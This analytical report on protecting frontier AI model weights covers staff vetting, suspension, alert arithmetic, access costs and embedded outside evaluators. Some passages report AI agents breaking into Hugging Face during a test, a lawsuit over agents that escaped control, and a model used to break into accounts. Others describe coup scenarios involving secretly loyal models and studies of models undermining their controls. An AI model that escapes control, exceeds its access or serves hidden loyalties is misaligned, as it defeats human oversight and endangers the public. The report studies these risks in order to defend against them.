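The developer would rescreen staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if someone moved to a higher level or monitoring raised a concern. Fifty custodians at SenL-5 would need about 46 routine rescreenings a year. If a custodian's circumstances changed at a random time, the next routine check would come six and a half months later on average, compared with nine months at SenL-1. The levels therefore differ more in the depth of the checks than in their frequency.

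All of this is a proposal, but Public Technical Identifiers has a simpler policy in force for the people who handle the internet's root key. Its regular background checks cover their criminal history, professional references and credit records, as far as national law allows. It must consider rejecting anyone with a recent pattern of bad debts or any conviction for a crime involving computers. If a check finds such a problem, the personnel department must discuss it with the person, who may be able to correct a mistake.

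AI companies have said less about their own checks. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring (reported in Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company wrote that applicants with false identities had targeted it and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined.

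### Removal without an accusation

The US military uses its Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may work with nuclear weapons, and it assumes that a person's trustworthiness can change from week to week. Before a candidate starts, a certifying official, usually the candidate's commander, interviews her and reviews her security investigation, service record and medical history. Once she starts work, she has to report her own problems, including any medicine that might affect her judgement, and her supervisors and colleagues have to report changes they notice in her.

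The official can suspend her from nuclear duties at once without accusing her of anything, for example if she is taking strong painkillers after an operation, going through a divorce or struggling with debt. She does other work until the problem has passed, then returns. Permanent removal is a separate decision. From 1975 to 1990, the programme permanently disqualified 2.5 to 5 per cent of certified personnel each year. At the same rate, the illustrative site would lose one or two custodians a year.

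Because suspension carries no blame, the commander can act on weak evidence. A manager who can only ignore a worry or call someone a possible spy will usually ignore it. Department of Defense rules similarly let officials withdraw a contractor's clearance for administrative reasons without prejudice to a later decision.

Self-reporting works only if staff believe that a suspension won't hurt their careers. After the cheating scandal among missile officers, an independent review in 2014 found that the reliability programme had come to focus too much on paperwork and inspections, and advised relying on commanders' judgement again. An AI developer that wanted staff to report their own troubles would have to protect their pay, including any project bonus, during a suspension.

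### From an alert to a suspension

Monitoring starts with records of logins, commands, file transfers, door entries and devices. Companies commonly use one program to collect the logs in one place, another to detect sensitive data leaving, and a third to flag behaviour that is unusual for that person. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), OpenAI was recruiting a senior investigator in late 2026 who could use all three kinds of program. The job involves combining logs, access records and interviews, and working with the HR, legal and IT departments.

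Such posts are fairly new. Anthropic's openings for this work rose from 14 in 2025 to 33 in 2026, and OpenAI's from 9 to 22, according to a count by the research firm Revelio Labs cited by Huxiu. A former Secret Service agent told The Straits Times' *Help wanted* that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. These hiring figures don't measure how well the companies' monitoring works.

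Suppose a custodian at the illustrative site enters the enclave at 2 a.m., with no fault on record to explain the visit. The software raises an alert, and an analyst checks the roster. An ordinary explanation, such as a shift swap with a sick colleague, would close most such cases. If the analyst finds none, an investigator looks at her earlier entries and commands and asks the personnel department whether it knows of a dispute or a resignation. A lawyer approves any further search. The investigator then has to decide whether to question her, which warns her, or keep watching, which leaves her with access. He can reduce the risk of continued access by quietly moving her to work outside the enclave.

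The SL5 draft would have security, legal and personnel staff run the insider-threat programme together, and would have access suspended when signs of risk appear. It doesn't specify who decides on a suspension. One workable arrangement is for the duty security officer to suspend anyone's access immediately for up to three days, after which a small panel that includes nobody from the investigation decides whether to extend the suspension. This power has to cover executives too, because security teams lack a veto and struggle to constrain senior managers, according to Huxiu.

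A suspension also has to be complete. Ding kept his access to Google's systems for weeks after an investigator had questioned him. Public Technical Identifiers requires managers to end a worker's privileges the moment the worker leaves, collect keys and badges, and change lock combinations where necessary. If it dismisses someone who runs its computers, a guard watches that person pack and leave. At the illustrative site, the operator would also have to replace the person's share of any quorum key.

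An attacker can also misuse an easy suspension process. A few anonymous complaints might get the most careful custodian suspended just before a theft, so an unusual run of accusations deserves its own investigation.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* shows why alerts should rarely lead straight to accusations. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and some US agencies use it to screen staff. The council imagined a workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies, and a test considerably more accurate than chance. If the agency set the test to catch 8 of the 10, the results would be:

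| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Loyal employees | 1,598 | 8,392 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,606 | 8,394 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 1,606 people who failed would be spies, or about 1 in 200. In general, if a share b of the workforce are spies, and the test flags a share s of spies and a share f of loyal employees, the chance that a flagged person is a spy is

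s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If 0.1 per cent of employees are spies, and a screening test flags 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of loyal employees, then only 0.5 per cent of the people it flags are spies. The share is this low because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy.

If the agency made the test harder to fail, as in the council's second example, only 41 people would fail, but they would include just 2 of the 10 spies. The council concluded that neither setting was acceptable for screening. It also thought that polygraphs would be less accurate in screening than in investigations of a specific event, where the examiner can ask about known facts. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

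The same arithmetic applies to software that scores employees' behaviour. Suppose it reviews each of the 50 custodians every week and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each time, producing 50 × 52 × 0.01 = 26 false alerts a year. If each custodian has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of compromise and the software catches 80 per cent of cases, it will produce 0.04 true alerts a year, or one for every 650 false ones. Monitoring works better with a short access list because an analyst can look into 26 alerts a year with some care. A company that monitored 5,000 people in the same way would have 2,600 false alerts a year, and its analysts would soon be closing them without reading them.

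A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. Suppose investigators compared the financial records of the 1,606 with their known income, and the comparison also flagged 80 per cent of spies but only 5 per cent of loyal employees. About 6 spies and 80 loyal employees would remain, so roughly 1 in 13 would be a spy. Those odds justify a discreet inquiry but are far too weak to justify dismissal. The gain disappears if both checks respond to the same thing, as when a divorce makes someone anxious in an interview and also uses up her savings.

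Alerts about forbidden actions are more informative than alerts about unusual people. If nobody at the site needs to connect a private drive to an enclave machine, almost every alert about one deserves attention. The operator can create more alerts of this kind by narrowing what staff are allowed to do.

### How organisations explain away warning signs

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw ten lessons from past insider failures, including the case of Bruce Ivins. They warn managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only at other organizations, that background checks will solve them, that colleagues will read warning signs correctly, or that staff follow the security rules.

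In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades, and he helped the FBI analyse the letters. The FBI eventually concluded that he had sent them. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

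His guilt is therefore open to dispute, but the warning signs are well documented. In 2000 he wrote to a former colleague about his paranoid and delusional thoughts, and joked about a tabloid headline on a paranoid man who worked with anthrax. The same year he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. Door records showed him alone in the containment laboratory on a series of nights shortly before the letters went out. That winter he tested areas outside the laboratory for stray spores and cleaned them with bleach without telling his superiors. The Army looked into the clean-up, but he kept his access, and in 2003 he received one of the Defense Department's highest civilian awards.

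A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later studied his medical records with a court's permission. It concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance, and that officials could have found the information if they had pursued it.

Each sign had a harmless explanation on its own. Colleagues knew Ivins as an eccentric who juggled and played the keyboard in church. Scientists work late, and a conscientious one might clean up a suspected spill. The information was also scattered. The friend had the emails, the counsellor knew about the plan, and the door system recorded his late nights. Managers had a reason to prefer the harmless explanations because the institute had few people with his expertise.

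Bunn and Sagan describe a similar failure in the case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend violent extremism, yet his superiors had given him favourable written evaluations and moved him to another post. The transfer passed the problem to someone else and spared them the work and conflict that a bad evaluation would have caused.

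Companies can also discount warnings about their own controls. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said staff had raised such concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

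Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their study can't show how many people display the same signs and never harm anyone. Because insider attacks are rare, most people who display these signs are harmless. The better lesson from the Ivins case is that someone should be responsible for reviewing all the warning signs about an employee together, with the power to move the employee to safer work while the facts are unclear. The reviewer should not be a manager who depends on that employee to finish a project.

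### Whether fair treatment reduces harm

Resentment appears in many insider cases, including the ByteDance intern's. Bunn and Sagan cite a US study of 49 cases of computer sabotage, 92 per cent of which followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. But millions of employees have such experiences without sabotaging anything, so the figure doesn't show that preventing these events would prevent sabotage.

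The best evidence of cause and effect comes from the psychologist Jerald Greenberg's 1990 study of theft at three factories owned by one American company. The company temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent at two of them. At one, managers explained the reasons at length and apologised, while at the other they made a short, unsympathetic announcement. Theft rose at both, but more where the explanation was poor, and stayed level at the third factory, where pay did not change. The study compared only three sites, and pilfering from a factory is very different from selling model weights.

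A 2016 report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, found fewer insider incidents at organisations whose staff felt supported. Its survey was small, and causation might run in the opposite direction, since a company that has had several incidents may trust its staff less.

These studies make it plausible that fair treatment reduces sabotage and petty theft driven by anger. They offer little evidence about planted agents or people whose families are being threatened by a foreign government. Support may still help a threatened employee if she trusts her employer enough to report the threat. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies when they receive threats, and possibly special protection for the few who could undermine security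 alone.

### The dispute over nationality

Mint reports that several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness. Infobae's *El Pentágono advierte sobre riesgos en Anthropic por empleados chinos* (2026) describes a court declaration of 17 March 2026 in which the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that Anthropic's many foreign staff, some of them from China, increased the risk because they might comply with China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. He wrote that other AI companies also employ foreigners, but that their leaders' assurances and record with the Pentagon reduced the risk.

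The declaration's argument about staff came from one side in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The wider dispute also concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost its challenge in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told reporters that the danger of infiltration was real, but that the industry regarded Anthropic as the company most rigorous about it.

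Public claims about actual spies are hard to assess. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was 90 per cent sure China had spies at the two companies, but his confidence is not evidence that others can check. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports his remark and the response of Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who called the remark irresponsible.

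The first argument against excluding foreign staff is that the companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. According to figures from the think tank MacroPolo, which Antena 3 also cites, Chinese researchers make up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States and Americans 37 per cent. A company that excluded foreign staff would lose many of the people who build its models, and some might join rivals abroad.

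Nationality may still help somewhat in assessing risk. A study by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people involved in state or commercial espionage in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, a proportion far above immigrants' share of the population. But the count also reflects whom investigators chose to pursue, and 583 of the spies were born in America. A hostile government can also threaten an employee's relatives who live within its reach, however loyal the employee is.

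An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose 20 of the 50 custodians are foreign nationals, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, and the other 30 each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The expected number of compromised custodians is 30 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.13 a year. Replacing the 20 with citizens would reduce it to 0.05. That is a substantial drop, but in any year 199 of every 200 people excluded would have posed no danger. The benefit would also shrink once foreign services responded by recruiting citizens.

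A person's specific foreign ties are a better basis for a vetting decision than her citizenship. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set the standards for US government security clearances. Officials applying them consider whether a person's foreign relatives, contacts and property could expose her to pressure. They also consider her debts, drug use and personal conduct. An American with a business partner in Shanghai may need more attention than a Chinese-born researcher whose whole family lives in California.

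### What private employers may not check

US law would stop most AI companies from copying the military's methods in full. Civil-rights law forbids discrimination based on national origin. An immigration statute generally bars employers from favoring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless another law or a government contract requires citizenship. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, was a permanent resident.

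The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, although Huxiu reports that some security officers recommend them. Disability law forbids medical questions before a job offer. Medical questions to employees must be job-related and necessary for the business, so a company could not routinely read a custodian's medical file as a military commander's staff can. Employers who use an outside firm for background checks need the applicant's written consent and must show her the report before rejecting her over it.

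State law adds further limits. Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy and background-check laws and Illinois's biometric data law as open problems for monitoring. The Illinois law requires employers to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, including for checks at an enclave's door. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a developer there could forbid a former custodian to reveal secrets but would struggle to keep her from working for a rival.

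A company can't search intelligence files, even if a candidate consents to every check. If a foreign intelligence service fabricated her entire history, the only evidence against her might be an intercepted message that the government keeps secret. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether private vetting can be enough. They call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and suggest that developers may also need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law.

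Nevo proposes that two federal agencies design a screening process for AI staff, with exemptions from employment law where necessary. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. It requires anyone who wants to enter the sensitive areas of a nuclear plant unescorted to give fingerprints for an FBI criminal-record check and undergo a psychological assessment, even though the plant is privately owned and most of these people hold no security clearance.

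Government vetting would not rule out insider threats, since Ames, Manning and Snowden all held clearances. Full clearances are also generally open only to citizens. Under the Department of Defense rules for private contractors, a non-citizen can receive only a "limited access authorization". A developer that relied on the clearance system would therefore have to keep many of its foreign researchers out of the enclave or persuade the government to create a different kind of approval for them. The SL5 draft lists equivalent screening for non-citizens and overseas offices among its open questions.

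## What strict access rules cost

Strict access rules slow almost every task for a custodian, even after she passes vetting. She loses minutes at doors, and the developer has to order buildings and chips years before it knows whether it will need them. Rules that are too strict can also make a site less safe.

### A working day at the enclave

Suppose a custodian at the illustrative site receives a report at the start of her shift that the model sometimes gives garbled answers. She leaves her phone outside, passes through the vestibule and waits for a partner, because nobody may be in the enclave alone. If each of the 50 custodians needs a partner at short notice four times a week and waits 20 minutes each time, they spend about 67 hours a week waiting, roughly the working hours of two full-time employees. This doesn't include the partners' time.

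Programmers usually find a fault through a series of small experiments. Twelve experiments at five minutes each would take an hour on an ordinary computer. Without interactive coding, if every change needs two hours of testing, signing and approval, the same search takes 24 working hours, or three eight-hour days.

She can recover much of this time by reproducing the fault elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues would let staff run less thoroughly reviewed code and lower-risk models in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. If ten of the twelve experiments can be run there, the search takes just under five hours. A fault that appears only with the real weights still has to be traced through the slower process.

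Fresh test data from outside may take weeks to review. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures for a delivery of 10 million documents, automatic screening leaves about 1,700 hours of human review. That would take five reviewers ten weeks if each worked 34 hours a week. Checking only a sample would be faster, but the developer would then have to release or discard the rest unread.

The colleague who could solve a researcher's problem may also be in another compartment. If 200 researchers work in eight separate compartments of 25, each can discuss a secret with 24 people instead of 199. Even colleagues with the right clearance have to write or travel if they work in different cities, because the draft bans video-conferencing equipment in Red Zones.

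The effect on the whole company depends on how much of its work falls under these rules. If a share s of the work takes k times as long, the total takes

1 − s + s × k

times as long. With k at 3, strict rules on half the work double the total time, while strict rules on a tenth of it add only 20 per cent. To get the same result with half the work still in the enclave, the operator would have to cut k from 3 to 1.4. Moving work out is often easier, provided that it really doesn't need the weights.

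### Buildings, training runs and recruits

A developer has to commit to the largest costs early. A Red Zone needs an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing and radio shielding. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can retrofit such features at short notice. Chip makers have to build security features into a processor before they finalise its design, so a developer has to request those features years ahead.

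Nevo argues that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot centres that run models without training them, and finally full-scale centres that the US government would own and private partners would help operate. He puts the cost of the full-scale centres at "tens of billions" of dollars, but doesn't say how much of that is for security and how much is for the data centres themselves. He also doesn't estimate lost research time or lost recruits.

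Strict isolation may also prevent a developer from training one model at several sites. In ordinary distributed training, groups of chips exchange updates after every step or every few steps. Under the draft, such large transfers between enclaves would have to go by courier. With one courier trip a day, a run of 100,000 steps that exchanged updates after every step would take about 274 years. Sites would therefore have to train separately and combine their results only occasionally. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule, and they ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be safe enough to relax it. Until someone settles that question, a developer planning for SL5 has a reason to put more chips in one place.

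The effect on recruitment is harder to estimate. Researchers with offers from several companies may prefer one that doesn't subject them to the vetting, travel notices and post-employment restrictions that apply to custodians. Many also come from universities, where people publish and argue openly, and AI companies have kept some of that culture partly to attract them. A developer can limit the loss of recruits by reserving the strictest conditions for the few jobs that require access to the weights.

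### Preparing early or moving fast

The SL5 Task Force and Nevo both favour paying for preparation now and deciding later whether to use it, which they call *optionality*. A developer would order the right chips, build suitable rooms and test the procedures, but keep working normally until its models became dangerous or valuable enough to justify the slowdown. Without preparation, a developer that discovered an urgent need for SL5 would have to wait years for buildings and hardware, instead of the six months the Task Force aims for.

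Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't do enough of this on their own. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, so it has too little reason to prevent one. It also falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. He therefore wants the US government to coordinate the work and pay for some of it. He adds that optionality "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". This is true of a locked room that nobody has to use yet, but less true of designing the room, which takes engineers' time from other work.

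The argument for speed starts from the same competition. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described the pressure on AI leaders when he wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This supports Nevo's claim that no company will slow down alone. People who put speed first can also argue that if a rival catches up through its own research, the leader has slowed itself for little gain. Strict rules also delay safety research, much of which involves probing and retraining the newest models.

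The disagreement between the two sides depends partly on how large the developer's lead is, how much strict rules reduce the chance of theft, and how much they delay the developer. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead, a theft would wipe out its lead, and strict rules would cut the chance of theft from 40 to 10 per cent. The rules then save an expected 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months of lead, so they are worth having if they delay the developer by less than that. If the lead is only three months, they save 0.9 months. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else if a dangerous model is stolen, which is the main reason Nevo wants government involvement.

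A Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November 2026 cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said the company kept most of its code in a single repository and that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. A shared repository helps engineers reuse and repair one another's code. OpenAI's was so large and complicated that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything in it, but AI agents can now search it. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach internal systems, including the repository.

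OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It thanked Hacktron for the findings and said it had acted to prevent similar attacks. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, and OpenAI said it now does. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the employees described years of practice and the company largely described its present controls. But the sources are anonymous, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring customers and investors before a planned stock-market listing.

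ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since taken the criticism of OpenAI's priorities to court, accusing the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety and accountability. His suit concerns AI agents that escaped control, not stolen secrets, and no court has ruled on it.

### Rules that staff work around

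Employees who can't do their jobs under a rule often find a way past it. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), by Ross Koppel, Sean Smith and colleagues, documents this in hospitals. Some hospitals had installed sensors that logged users out when they walked away, and staff put foam cups over the sensors to keep the computers unlocked. One team expected its most junior member to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so the machines wouldn't time out.

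In a 2017 survey of 299 medical staff by Ayal Hassidim and colleagues, about 74 per cent said they had obtained a colleague's password, including all 45 junior doctors in training. Trainees often had to do tasks for which they had no login or too few permissions. The sample was not random, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere.

Office workers behave similarly. Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company for *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014). When the official rules did not fit their work, many employees devised their own precautions, which were often weaker and which managers did not know about. For example, some protected a shared folder with a password the whole team knew because getting formal permissions changed took too long.

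Custodians have more reason to comply than these employees did, since they know that the site monitors them and that a violation could end their careers. Impatient staff also can't get around a physical limit, such as a line that is unable to carry 2 terabytes. The rules most likely to be broken are those that depend on cooperation. A custodian may approve a partner's commands without reading them because the partner did the same for her. Researchers may discuss a secret over lunch because the approved room is always full, or save results outside the enclave to avoid asking for them twice.

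The operator can predict much of the burden of access rules from the time each one takes. A three-minute check is a minor nuisance once a day, but 20 of them take an hour. Supervisors should therefore record how long people wait and how often they ask for exceptions, and shorten the procedure before staff start skipping steps. Punishing every shortcut would mostly lead staff to hide the shortcuts they take.

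### When the second person is too slow

NIST warns that dual authorisation can also delay an emergency response. Suppose two people are on call and each answers within five minutes 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other. A command that needs both of them will be late in 19 per cent of emergencies, compared with 1 per cent if either can approve it.

Physical security can lengthen an outage, as Facebook found on 4 October 2021. A mistaken command during maintenance disconnected its data centres and took its services offline for about six hours. Engineers had to go to the buildings because they couldn't fix the fault remotely. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote afterwards that the repair was slowed because the sites were designed to be hard to enter and their equipment hard to modify. He thought better security every day was worth a slower recovery from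 a rare failure.

A worse possibility is that a barrier nobody outside can override will protect a saboteur inside, as happened on Germanwings Flight 9525 in March 2015. Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. When the captain left the cockpit, his co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators then recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, but German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that it did not make flights safer.

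At an isolated AI facility, one person acting alone should be able to cut the power or open a door in a fire, as well as shut down the model. The operator also needs a plan for rescue crews, since the SL5 draft's escort rule, read literally, applies even to a paramedic. The operator could admit rescuers at once, have the nearest custodian go in with them, and search for missing drives and new devices once the emergency is over. A thief could set off the fire alarm to exploit this exception, so guards should also hold everyone who leaves at a nearby assembly point and check them before letting them go.

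### Fewer witnesses to misconduct at the top

A short access list keeps out thieves, but it also reduces the number of people who might notice and report misconduct by the organisation's own leaders. The same formula describes both effects. If m people see something wrong and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.95ᵐ.

If each witness independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting misconduct, the chance that at least one reports it is 92 per cent with 50 witnesses and 40 per cent with 10. The real chance is probably lower in a small group, because the members know one another well and a leader may have picked them for their loyalty.

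*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the most serious version of this concern. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The head of a company or government project might use powerful models that nobody outside knew about, or have models trained to be secretly loyal to him, and would need only the few people with access to keep quiet.

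This argument concerns future systems, and no one has attempted such a coup. But its logic also applies to smaller abuses, such as hiding a failed safety test from the board. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites an earlier warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

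Reformers have proposed protected reporting channels, independent audits and a division of authority. A reporting channel for secret work must lead to someone who is legally allowed to hear the secret. One model is a 1998 law that lets US intelligence agency staff take an urgent classified complaint to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The law's protection against retaliation covers employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, so a guard or technician who saw something wrong might have to rely on more general laws.

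Auditors can look for problems that employees don't report out of fear or loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to test models for hidden loyalties, and want several independent parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities so that no single group controls them. They also favour strong internal security, because a leader will find it harder to corrupt a model if every change leaves a record.

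Splitting authority means the person who directs the research does not also choose the custodians, run the monitoring and decide who loses access. At the illustrative site, someone who reports to the board could give the second approval for any change to the model's training goals, because two approvals are a weak check on an executive who can dismiss both approvers.

Whether people use a reporting channel depends on what happened to those who spoke before. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three had worked closely on an outside report about OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what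 the researchers shared, but colleagues may still conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous.

### Grading access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators could serve as extra witnesses, but an operator has to let them in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and evaluators need access similar to an employee's to check these.

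At an illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent per person per year, adding six evaluators to the 50 custodians with sole access to the weights would raise the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent. If every dangerous action needed two approvals, the chance of a corrupt pair would rise from 0.12 to 0.15 per cent. Both increases are small, and many evaluators don't need the weights.

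Hurel and colleagues offer a way to match access to the task. With support from Google, they held three workshops from October to December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in total. They distinguish three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds partial information about the model's workings, and *white-box* access covers everything, including weights and training data. They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access.

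| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Read its weights and other internals | High | Not applicable | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| See test results | Not applicable | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate even questioning a model as a medium theft risk, because its answers can help train an imitation. They call their ratings indicative, and a developer should adjust them to its own circumstances. They pair the ratings with controls such as logged sessions, rooms from which nothing can be exported, and credentials that expire automatically when the evaluation ends.

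An evaluator at an isolated site could often study the weights without handling them. She would write her analysis program outside, custodians would run the signed program in the enclave, and only the results would leave. She would need to be sure that the custodians ran the program unaltered. The SL5 draft calls for chips that can prove their identity and configuration cryptographically, which would help, and she could also watch the run under escort.

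### How far the companies have kept their pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access that day.

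Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. They probably have no direct access to model weights either, because weights reveal much of a model's architecture.

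Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to them. These terms are better than Reuters had expected earlier the same week, when it reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

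The arrangement also limits leaks between companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it may share details when an assessment requires them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Their work is narrower, and it is short where the companies have given dates. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of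 OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards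 for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Anthropic has carried out much of its pledge, while OpenAI's effort so far falls well short of employee-like access. thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, a check that was central to the original promise. Independence is also a problem at both companies, because each chooses its own evaluators. SE Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff to be a real check, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

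Some of OpenAI's restrictions have a plausible security purpose. A company-wide message archive contains secrets that an assessor of one training run doesn't need, and giving an outsider an account would create another login for an attacker to steal. The approved list of employees is harder to justify on security grounds, since the assessors already work on site under confidentiality terms. The list lets the company know who wants to talk to the assessors, which may deter an employee from reporting something about her managers.
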